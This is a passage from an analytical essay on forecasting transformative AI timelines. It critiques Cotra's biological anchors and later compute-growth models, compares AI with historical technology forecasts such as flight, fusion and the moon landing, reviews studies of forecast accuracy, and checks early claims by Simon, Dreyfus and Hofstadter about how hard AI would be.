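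Yudkowsky also expected estimates based on biological anchors to be too high, because researchers find methods that need less computation as knowledge about building AI accumulates. An estimate that assumes researchers must repeat evolution, for example, is almost certain to be too high. He therefore thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he conceded that this was a separate argument, based on his own view of AI. If biological anchors carry no information, they can't show whether a forecast is right or too late.

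### What the defenders claimed

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, responded to the 20-watt argument in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI systems improved steadily as they used more power, had seemed insect-like at about an insect's consumption, and were now approaching a brain's, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met conditions like these, because AI systems had improved predictably with more of it and the main reason to want more power would be to compute more.

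This is a good reason to prefer computation to watts. Computation also has the kind of connection to capability that Bartha's account of analogy requires, because more computation makes AI systems more capable. But a forecaster can know that every tenfold increase in computation improves an AI system without knowing whether the system will match a person at 10^28 operations or 10^37.

The other main defense was that the anchors limit when transformative AI is likely to arrive. Karnofsky argued this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, and researchers may find a cheaper one, so the year when brute force becomes affordable could be a rough latest date for transformative AI. Yudkowsky replied that this argument holds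 only if brute force would succeed. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving long before it reached human level. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-3, though their developers have changed the training methods as well as the scale.

Using several anchors might also bracket the answer. If a human lifetime is too low and evolution too high, the right figure lies between them, and a weighted average could come close even if every anchor is wrong. But the range from 10^28 to 10^41 is 13 orders of magnitude, or 33 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. The limits are informative only if there is reason to trust both, and the average depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgment. The economist David Roodman's main criticism in his April 2020 review, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was Cotra's willingness to mix different approaches. Yudkowsky argued more bluntly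 that using a fundamentally wrong method in several different ways doesn't make it right.

The strongest evidence for Cotra's general approach came from the history of algorithms. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that computation had grown much more than the number of people working on AI, and that it had driven most of the field's progress, partly by making new algorithms practical to develop. If good algorithms tend to appear soon after the hardware that suits them, a forecaster can predict AI progress from hardware without knowing what the algorithms will be.

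Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, tested part of this with chess. The program that won the 1995 computer chess championship could have won with about 50 times less computation if it had used modern algorithms. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But better algorithms were essential for playing at the level of 2015, because adding computation to the old ones barely helped. The measured value of an algorithm therefore depends heavily on the target level of performance.

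### How the growth estimates turned out

By 2026 forecasters could compare Cotra's trends with several years of data. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), also by Alexander, found that she had been roughly right about spending and the price of computation, and so had largely foreseen the boom in data centers. She had not accounted for developers training their models for longer. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low, at 30% a year instead of 200%. Over ten years, effective compute grows 14-fold at 30% a year and 59,000-fold at 200%.

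Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected total effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. He describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about 12 orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to cover at the expected rate, ending in 2042, and 12 years at the measured rate, ending in 2032. The assumed rate may have been lower than he reports, since 2042 is well before Cotra's median. John Crox, whose 2025 work Alexander relied on, puts the rate in the original version of Davidson's later model at about 2.5-fold. That rate matches the product of Cotra's three trends after 2025, and at that rate the same growth would take 30 years, ending in 2050.

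The error in algorithmic progress came from a failed comparison. Cotra relied mainly on the OpenAI image recognition study that Davidson later used, which found a halving time of 16 months, or growth of 68% a year. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test but would have no such test for transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment caused a little under a third of the error, and the image recognition figure caused the rest.

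Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the available gains. Christiano's chess comparison had shown a similar pattern. Cotra also capped how much algorithms could ever improve, at about 100-fold for the short-horizon anchor. At the measured rate, researchers would reach that cap in a little over four years.

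Cotra had called her estimate of algorithmic progress the weakest part of the report. She had spent less time on it than on the other main inputs and expected many readers to change her figure. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist quoted that admission in an early critique, arguing that a model that looked complicated could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important trends instead of ranges.

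Alexander had missed the problem in his own check in 2022. He assumed that algorithms would improve faster, but he also assumed lower spending and slower economic growth and hardware progress, and he changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. Some of them made the forecast earlier and others made it later, so their small combined effect didn't show how much each one mattered. Changing one input at a time would have been a better test.

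### Davidson's successor model and the 2030 date

Davidson returned to the question in 2023 with *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which makes two main changes to Cotra's model. Hardware and algorithms improve in response to research investment, instead of following the steady trends Cotra assumed. AI systems also speed up research before they can do all of it, which attracts more investment and shortens the remaining time. Davidson's best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. His median estimate of the requirement for AGI was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

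According to Alexander, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He adds that the model gives about 2030 when Crox recalculates it with measured growth. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) shows that faster growth was only part of the reason:

| Version of Davidson's model | AI can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Measured growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
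| Lower requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Crox's final average, allowing for growth to slow | About 2030 |

The lower requirement came from what AI systems could already do. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 operations of effective compute and could automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Applying that assumption from 2.5% put full automation at about 2 × 10^32 operations, 5,000 times less than the 10^36 in the original model.

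The 2030 date doesn't show that Cotra's method works with better growth figures, because Crox replaced the biological requirement with an extrapolation from current systems. He calls this the more debatable of his two changes. The 2.5% is a rough estimate within a range of 1% to 10%, and the six orders of magnitude came from Davidson's judgment. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, a starting point of 1% and much slower growth, Crox got 2035 or 2036. With his most aggressive assumptions, AI would be able to automate every task by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December.

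### Whether anyone has tested the anchors

Alexander concluded that the anchors had not been the problem, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. He also thought the differences between the horizons were small compared with the 12 orders of magnitude left to cross. This seems to understate them, since the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, or more than 12 years at Cotra's growth rate.

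In a reply on LessWrong, one writer objected to the idea that absurd estimates can cancel out. The writer imagined an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, but whose low estimate assumes the Second Coming and whose high estimate assumes that aliens will share their technology. The 2.5% forecast looks sensible, but anyone who saw the calculation would stop trusting the economist. Similarly, an anchor that consists mostly of the nervous activity of worms is a reason to doubt the process that produced the other anchors. Averaging reduces random errors in reasonable estimates of the same quantity, but it doesn't help if the estimates have no connection to that quantity.

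The objection answers Alexander's defense. If removing the strange anchors barely changes the result, they added no support for it, and the remaining anchor must be justified without them. But the objection doesn't prove the brain-sized anchors wrong, because Cotra derived them differently from the evolution anchor and gave evolution only 10% of the weight.

Alexander and the LessWrong critic also disagree about whether the change of method Yudkowsky expected has already happened. Since 2024, developers have improved AI systems by letting them compute for longer while answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm, while the LessWrong critic thinks it is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. It let AI systems improve without the growth in training that Cotra's model tracks. However, it adds to the cost of every answer, so people can reasonably disagree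 about how far it changes the long-term trend.

Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing each of Cotra's inputs with his own estimates and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions. Even on his account, the framework helped him organize his beliefs but didn't determine the date, since Cotra used the same framework and got 2050.

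The anchors lead to different predictions, and the faster growth in effective compute will soon let us check them. This table starts from 10^23 operations in 2020 and assumes constant growth, without Cotra's limits on spending or algorithms.

| Anchor | Reached at 2.5-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
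| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

At the measured rate, developers have already passed the median for the lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest of the six and which Cotra gave only 5% weight. It is little evidence for or against the other five, because nobody has yet trained a system with as much effective compute as they require.

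Alexander argues that the shortest horizon is also ruled out, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon describes how much experience it takes during training to tell whether a model is improving, which can differ from the length of the tasks the model can do afterward. Language models, for example, learn a great deal from predicting the next word and can then write whole programs.

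Comparisons with animals would be a more direct test, because AI systems passed the computing power of simple brains years ago. Cotra compared DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system with a honeybee, whose brain uses about as much computation, and judged the two about equally impressive. Alexander couldn't see what it meant to call a system that plays StarCraft about as impressive as an insect that finds flowers. Without a common scale of ability, such a comparison can't show how much computation an AI system needs to match a brain.

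AGI's arrival may not show whether the anchors are reliable either. If growth continues at the measured rate, any arrival date from 2029 to 2037 will be within two years of the date implied by one of the five remaining anchors, so at least one of them will appear to have been right.

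## What flight, fission, fusion and the moon landing can show

In October 1903, just after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River on takeoff, a New York Times editorial writer used evolution to estimate how long it would take to build one that worked. The writer supposed that a bird would need 1,000 to 10,000 years to evolve working wings, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need 1 million to 10 million years to build a flying machine. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later.

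People who argue about AI often cite this forecast and a few others like it, some to show that technology arrives sooner than experts expect and others to show that it arrives much later. Large samples of less famous forecasts are more informative, though they are better evidence of the size of the errors than of their direction.

### The famous forecasts

| Goal | Forecast | What the forecaster knew | Outcome | Error |
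|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Wilbur Wright, 1901: not for 50 years | His glider had about a third of the lift he had calculated | First flight, December 1903 | 48 years too pessimistic |
| Powered flight | New York Times, October 1903: one to ten million years | Langley's machine had crashed | The same flight | At least a million years too pessimistic |
| Nuclear energy | Ernest Rutherford, 1933: "moonshine" | Splitting atoms used far more energy than it released | Chain reaction, December 1942 | No date given; it took nine years |
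| Chain reaction | Enrico Fermi, 1939: 10% chance that it was possible | Uranium atoms could split, but perhaps without releasing enough neutrons | The same reaction, which Fermi directed | No date given; it took under four years |
| Controlled fusion | Homi Bhabha, 1955: within 20 years | Hydrogen bombs worked | Ignition in 2022; no commercial power by 2026 | 47 years too optimistic for ignition, at least 51 for power |
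| Moon landing | John F. Kennedy, 1961: by the end of the decade | The US had made one 15-minute spaceflight | Landing, July 1969 | On time |
| Human genome | Project planners, 1990: 15 years | Sequencing worked but was slow and expensive | Declared complete, April 2003 | Two years too pessimistic |
| Cancer | Campaigners, 1969: a cure by 1976 | Drugs worked against a few cancers | No general cure by 2026 | At least 50 years too optimistic |

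Some of these errors depend on how we define the goal. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got about 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from 2.05 million joules of laser light, but its lasers drew roughly 300 million joules from the grid. ITER, the largest international fusion project, isn't scheduled to run on full fusion fuel until 2039. The Human Genome Project finished early only if 92% of the genome counts as finished. Other researchers filled in most of the rest in 2022, 17 years after the original deadline.

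Kennedy's forecast was also a commitment, and the project got as much money as it turned out to need. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush set a similar goal of landing people on Mars by 2019, but Congress didn't fund it. Because hardly anyone cites Bush's goal in arguments about AI, Apollo looks more typical than it was.

The cancer forecast was an argument by analogy. In 1969 campaigners bought a newspaper advertisement asking President Nixon to cure cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. It quoted Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, who thought the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. Nixon made the same comparison in 1971 and added the splitting of the atom. But engineers in 1961 mostly understood how to reach the moon, while doctors in 1969 did not understand what caused most cancers. The US death rate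 from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

### Why the list supports either conclusion

Suppose someone forecasts that AGI is 20 years away, and we adjust the forecast by the error in one of the famous cases. Wright expected flight to take 50 years, and it took about two. If the AGI forecast is wrong by the same proportion, AGI will arrive within a year. Bhabha expected fusion within 20 years, and after 71 years nobody sells fusion power. If the AGI forecast is wrong by that proportion, AGI will arrive in 2097 at the earliest.

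Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that authors who think long-range forecasting is feasible pick a few forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it is impossible pick a few that failed badly.

Toby Ord and Yudkowsky used flight and fission to argue that a technology can seem remote even to leading experts shortly before it arrives. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a LessWrong post by Michael Aird, accepts the facts but questions how much they show. Wright made his remark privately, to his brother, during years of work on the problem, and the public knows of it only because he recalled it in a 1908 speech. Rutherford may have deliberately played down atomic energy. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when a colleague asked what he meant, he said 10%. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in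 ten, so Fermi may have been well calibrated, though we would need many more of his forecasts to know.

Commenters on *Failures in technology forecasting?* raised two good objections to this defense of Fermi. First, most people take "remote possibility" to mean much less than 10%, so the phrase would have misled the public even if Fermi's own estimate was sound. Second, the estimate shows how little anyone knew in early 1939. Fermi did not yet know whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible, and experiments showed within months that it did.

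They also disagreed about Rutherford. Leo Szilard read a report of the "moonshine" speech, was annoyed by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterward. Aird suggested that this connection made the failed forecast less surprising. A commenter replied that it made technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery. The commenter seems right about predictability, but forecasts rarely inspire the discoveries that refute them, so this case is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong.

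Daniel Kokotajlo defended the use of hand-picked cases more generally. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and flight and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances took nearly everyone by surprise. This is a reasonable argument for not ruling out a surprise, but the 2% figure is only a minimum, and it depends on who draws up the list of 100. It also doesn't measure how often important goals take much longer than people expect.

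### What separates the cases

The famous projects differed in ways that plausibly affected how long they took.

| Project, at the time of the forecast | Did people know the science? | Could they measure progress? | Was money the main limit? | Did partial success pay for the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, 1901 | Partly; the published figures for lift were misleading | Yes, with gliders and a wind tunnel | No | No |
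| Fission, 1933 | No | No, because nobody knew which reaction to study | No | No |
| Fusion, 1955 | They knew the reaction, but not how to control the hot gas | Yes | Partly | No |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; the government paid in advance |
| Human genome, 1990 | Yes | Yes, by counting the DNA letters read | Yes | Partly; researchers could use each piece at once |
| Cancer, 1969 | No | Slowly, from survival and death rates | No | Yes, through treatments for particular cancers |
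| AGI, 2026 | Partly | Yes on benchmarks; no agreed measure for AGI itself | Partly | Yes |

How well people understood the science fits the outcomes best. The two projects with well-understood science finished on time or early. The dated forecasts for flight, fusion and cancer were wrong by about half a century or more, in both directions. Wright and Bhabha each lacked important knowledge and couldn't tell how long it would take to find. Wright found it in one autumn by testing small wings in a wind tunnel, while fusion researchers needed decades to learn how to keep a hot gas stable. Missing knowledge is therefore a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but it doesn't show whether the forecast should be early or late.

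AI developers know how to make their systems more capable, but they don't know whether the same methods will lead to AGI. In this respect AGI is more like flight in 1901 or fusion in 1955 than like Apollo, so the range of plausible dates should be wide.

Progress on particular tasks is easier to forecast because people can measure it. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) cite a 1995 textbook's correct prediction, based on a plot of chess programs' ratings since 1965, that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. They found no such measure for human-level AI, and people still disagree about which benchmark scores would amount to AGI.

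The clearest difference from fusion is that AI companies can sell systems that fall well short of the goal. A fusion reactor that uses more power than it produces earns nothing, so its developers depend on governments and patient investors. Sales of today's AI systems help pay for the next ones and attract investment to cover the rest, so a long delay from lack of funding is less likely. But sales don't guarantee success, since drug companies have sold cancer treatments for decades without finding a general cure.

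These explanations all came after the outcomes were known. With six projects and four features, someone can nearly always find a feature that fits the outcomes. A better test would use projects chosen without regard to their outcomes.

### Searching for sudden jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on an AI Impacts study of how often technology advances suddenly. The study covered 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of normal progress the record represented. They found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress in at least one trend, and another five that clearly represented between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 looked like sudden jumps, but the trends were too irregular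 for the researchers to be confident.

Nuclear weapons were one of the ten. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT had risen from 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. At the earlier pace of two doublings per thousand years, that increase would have taken more than 5,000 years. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for an explosion of the same size, so the jump may not appear on a graph of cost.

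The list includes the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, but not the Wright brothers' first flight. Their 1903 airplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Airplanes then improved for 16 years without affecting the record for Atlantic crossings, because none could fly far enough. When one could, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Forecasters might have seen this jump coming if they had followed the speed and range of airplanes, but not from the record of ocean crossings alone.

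The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The SS Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against steady or exponential growth, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the researchers used warships for comparison, and the growth in warship size had been accelerating. If the trend includes that acceleration, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

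About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. Grace treats this as an upper limit for technology in general, because the project looked for trends that people suspected of having jumps. On average, each trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, which gives a particular trend about a 1% chance of one in a decade. That figure could be too high because of how the researchers chose the trends, or too low for modern technology because some of the records go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800.

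Jumps were much more common in product features, such as ship size, than in other measures. Including less certain jumps, product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no large jumps. In chess, a 2008 program stood out for being just four years ahead of the trend. We can't conclude much about AI from two trends, especially since both end before today's systems.

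The study does give forecasters a reason to take a jump seriously. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance) from around 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero. Related materials raised it to about 125 degrees within a year. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump far ahead of a trend should expect progress to stay fast rather than return to its old rate.

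### Scoring large sets of forecasts

Other researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) used a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" to appear by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a larger collection that a consulting firm had assembled for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes the same firm's later work for Open Philanthropy on forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

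| Study | Forecasts | Where they came from | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | One list from 1967 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Technology forecasts of various lengths | The event happened within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 16 documents that Open Philanthropy chose for rigor and relevance | The same, or within a stated range | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
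| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Three reports or books, a magazine article and a novel | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the predictions were scored. If someone in 1990 predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success. Mullins would count it as a failure, because 2005 is outside the allowed period of 2011 to 2029. Kott and Perconti also left out vague predictions and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Their result suggests that informed people can often name technologies that will exist in 20 or 30 years, which is easier than predicting when each one will arrive.

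Long-range technology forecasts succeeded 14% of the time in one study and 37% in the other. Both studies used the 30% rule, so scoring doesn't explain the difference. The studies used different documents, and Open Philanthropy had picked the second set partly for its rigor. The higher success rate may come from better documents or from some other difference between the two samples.

Either figure is a useful check on a confident date for AGI. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 2026 that AGI is 20 years away would be correct if AGI arrived between 2040 and 2052. If such forecasts are correct 14% to 37% of the time, someone with no better information should give AGI a 14% to 37% chance of arriving in that period, and should think it more likely to arrive earlier, later or not at all.

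Fye and colleagues found, as did Mullins, that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. These counts leave out the worst cases of optimism, because an event that has never happened has no date to compare with the forecast. They are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the common belief that technologists are too optimistic. According to Albright, more than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" did not appear in the 20th century.

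Mullins reports that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. The gap is less convincing than it looks because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and a NASA study supplied 28 of the 80 trend forecasts and half of their successes. Without the NASA study, the success rate for trend forecasts falls to 37%, about the same as for technology forecasts in general. The earlier study by Fye and colleagues also favored quantitative methods, though it found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when.

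Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others in three of the studies. Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better. Kott and Perconti gave an average score of 0.87 to forecasts about technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 to forecasts about those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and armor. Albright attributed the difference to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. Following trends should also help with forecasts of computing power and benchmark scores.

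### Whether one technology's rate of progress predicts another's

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* had predicted and found the magazine's record poor. It suggests that forecasters would do better to watch how fast technologies are improving. Two larger studies tested this approach by hindcasting, which means using only the data available at some past date to forecast later outcomes that are already known.

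*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer parts and energy sources. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer unrelated to the Wright brothers, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

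Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 they left out, because its cost rose. They made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years ahead for the remaining technologies, whose rates of improvement varied widely. At their historical rates, transistors become about 150 times cheaper in ten years, while aluminum becomes 18% cheaper. A forecaster who used one technology's rate to predict another's costs could be wrong by a factor of a hundred within a decade.

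But the errors followed a common pattern. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for how erratic each technology's costs were, the errors grew with time in much the same way for all of them. Leaving out two corrections, the formula is

typical error = K × √(t + t²/m)

In this formula, t is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of past data, and K is how far a typical year departs from the trend. The error is in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.69 means the forecast is off by a factor of two. The first term under the root comes from future surprises, which add up over time. The second comes from not knowing the true rate of improvement, and it matters more when m is small.

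Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar panels, over which the price fell by about 10% a year and K was 0.15. If that trend continues, the price falls from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 15 cents in 2030. The formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √(17 + 8.8), or 0.76, which is a factor of about two in either direction. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and correcting for this raises the factor to nearly three. This gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the 2030 price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper than in 2013.

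The rate in this forecast came entirely from solar panels. The other technologies supplied the correction for runs of good and bad years, and evidence that the error range could be trusted. AI forecasters could likewise take the rate of progress on a benchmark from its own history and use other technologies to judge how far such trends usually stray. Brundage proposed building on this kind of research in 2015, in *Modeling Progress in AI*, but warned that the right measure of progress isn't always easy to find.

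Most AI benchmarks have short histories, which makes long forecasts from them very uncertain. For a forecast 20 years ahead from five years of data, the terms under the root are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the squared error comes from not knowing the true rate. With 33 years of data, their sum falls from 100 to 32. Unlike the costs in these studies, benchmarks also have a maximum score, so a constant rate of improvement can't continue for long.

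Neither study could include controlled fusion, because testing a cost trend requires several years of data and nobody has sold fusion power. Both samples therefore contain only technologies that already worked. The studies' error ranges can help forecast how quickly an existing AI system will become cheaper, but they don't account for the possibility that a goal such as AGI will stay out of reach for decades.

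## Checking past claims about how hard AI would be

Past claims about how hard AI would be offer a more direct test than the history of flight or solar panels, and many of the best-known ones are now old enough to check. Some overestimated the difficulty and others underestimated it, often because people judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for a human.

### Claims that AI would be easy

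*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, August 1955) suggested that ten people spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. It claimed that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", but people often retell it as a plan to build human-level AI in one summer.

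That claim is hard to score because nobody defined a "significant advance". The most impressive program at the 1956 workshop was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had mostly designed it before they arrived.

The proposal's assumption about hardware is easier to check. McCarthy and colleagues accepted that computers might be too slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the difficulty of writing the programs. The IBM 704, a leading computer of the time, could do about 12,000 additions a second. At that speed, the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 would take about 800 billion years. Better algorithms might cut that time enormously, but capacity still seems unlikely to have been a minor obstacle.

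Simon and Newell made bolder predictions. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech in which Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that a person had posed; clearly by 2026 |
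| A computer will write music that critics value | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | It never happened |

The chess forecast took 40 years to come true instead of ten. Simon based the forecasts on a few programs, and warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". One program played decent checkers, another composed music in the style of Palestrina, and the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. A year later, Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" to get from existing programs to the problem-solving power they had forecast. Their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

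Their mistake was to assume that the remaining problems were like the ones they had solved. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described the same mistake in machine translation, where researchers solved many problems in the first year and thought a working system was close. They had solved the easiest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. The Logic Theorist's success was also less informative than it looked. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes by a mechanical procedure, although Simon had described the Logic Theorist's work as creative and intuitive.

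In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who did not share this optimism, bet McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him at chess within ten years. Levy won the bet.

### Claims that AI would be hard

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected many of these early failures for the RAND Corporation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He objected to researchers who counted any step toward human intelligence as progress, because a method can bring them closer to a goal without being able to reach it. If any such step counted, he wrote, the first person to climb a tree had made "tangible progress toward flight to the moon".

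His other comparison was with alchemists, who had learned to distill mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Physicists eventually made gold from lead, but only by changing atomic nuclei, which alchemists knew nothing about. Both comparisons assume that early success came from a method that can't reach the goal.

Dreyfus argued that people rely on abilities that digital computers lack, such as tolerating ambiguity and noticing what matters without checking every possibility. He sorted intelligent activities into four groups and said how far a digital computer could go in each, which makes his claims unusually easy to check.

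| Activity | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rote association, such as word-by-word translation | Computers can do it | Correct |
| Simple formal tasks, such as checkers | Computers can do it | Correct |
| Complex formal tasks, such as chess and Go | Possible only to a small extent | Computers beat the best players in 1997 and 2016 |
| Everyday activities, such as using language | "Totally intractable" for digital computers | Digital computers now translate and hold conversations |

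Dreyfus was right to expect little from the methods of the day, and anyone who believed him in 1965 would have made better ten-year forecasts than anyone who believed Simon. But in the long run he was wrong about where the limit was. He thought that progress in language would need a machine other than the digital computer, perhaps one like the device Claude Shannon had imagined, which would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on digital computers. Dreyfus's tree comparison applied to one way of programming computers, but he took it to apply to digital computers in general.

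In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four fields that Dreyfus had described as stagnating: game playing, translation, pattern recognition and problem solving. Wollowski judged that neural networks now outperformed humans in all of them except problem solving. AI's mathematical results of 2026 make that exception doubtful too.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a narrower claim in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that programs able to beat everyone at chess would not be limited to chess. "They will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might prefer to talk about poetry. He presented this as a personal opinion that could change. He reasoned that people play great chess by stepping back from the position and thinking about it in general terms, so a machine would have to do the same.

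Deep Blue played chess without the general intelligence Hofstadter had predicted it would need. It examined some 200 million positions a second, and Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* points out that it couldn't have told anyone what checkmate is. Davis wrote after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996. He considered the prediction thoroughly disproved, but thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by thinking about the program's weaknesses. Deep Blue won the rematch the next year. Davis had allowed for that and held that a reasoner able to abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable. That may be true of general intelligence, but it doesn't support Hofstadter's prediction, which was about what chess requires.

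Hofstadter himself told a reporter in 1996 that he "used to think chess required thought" and had realized that it didn't. He still believed that some human achievement would mark the arrival of real intelligence, but he had replaced chess with great music and literature, which he thought required a soul.

### A hundred years for Go

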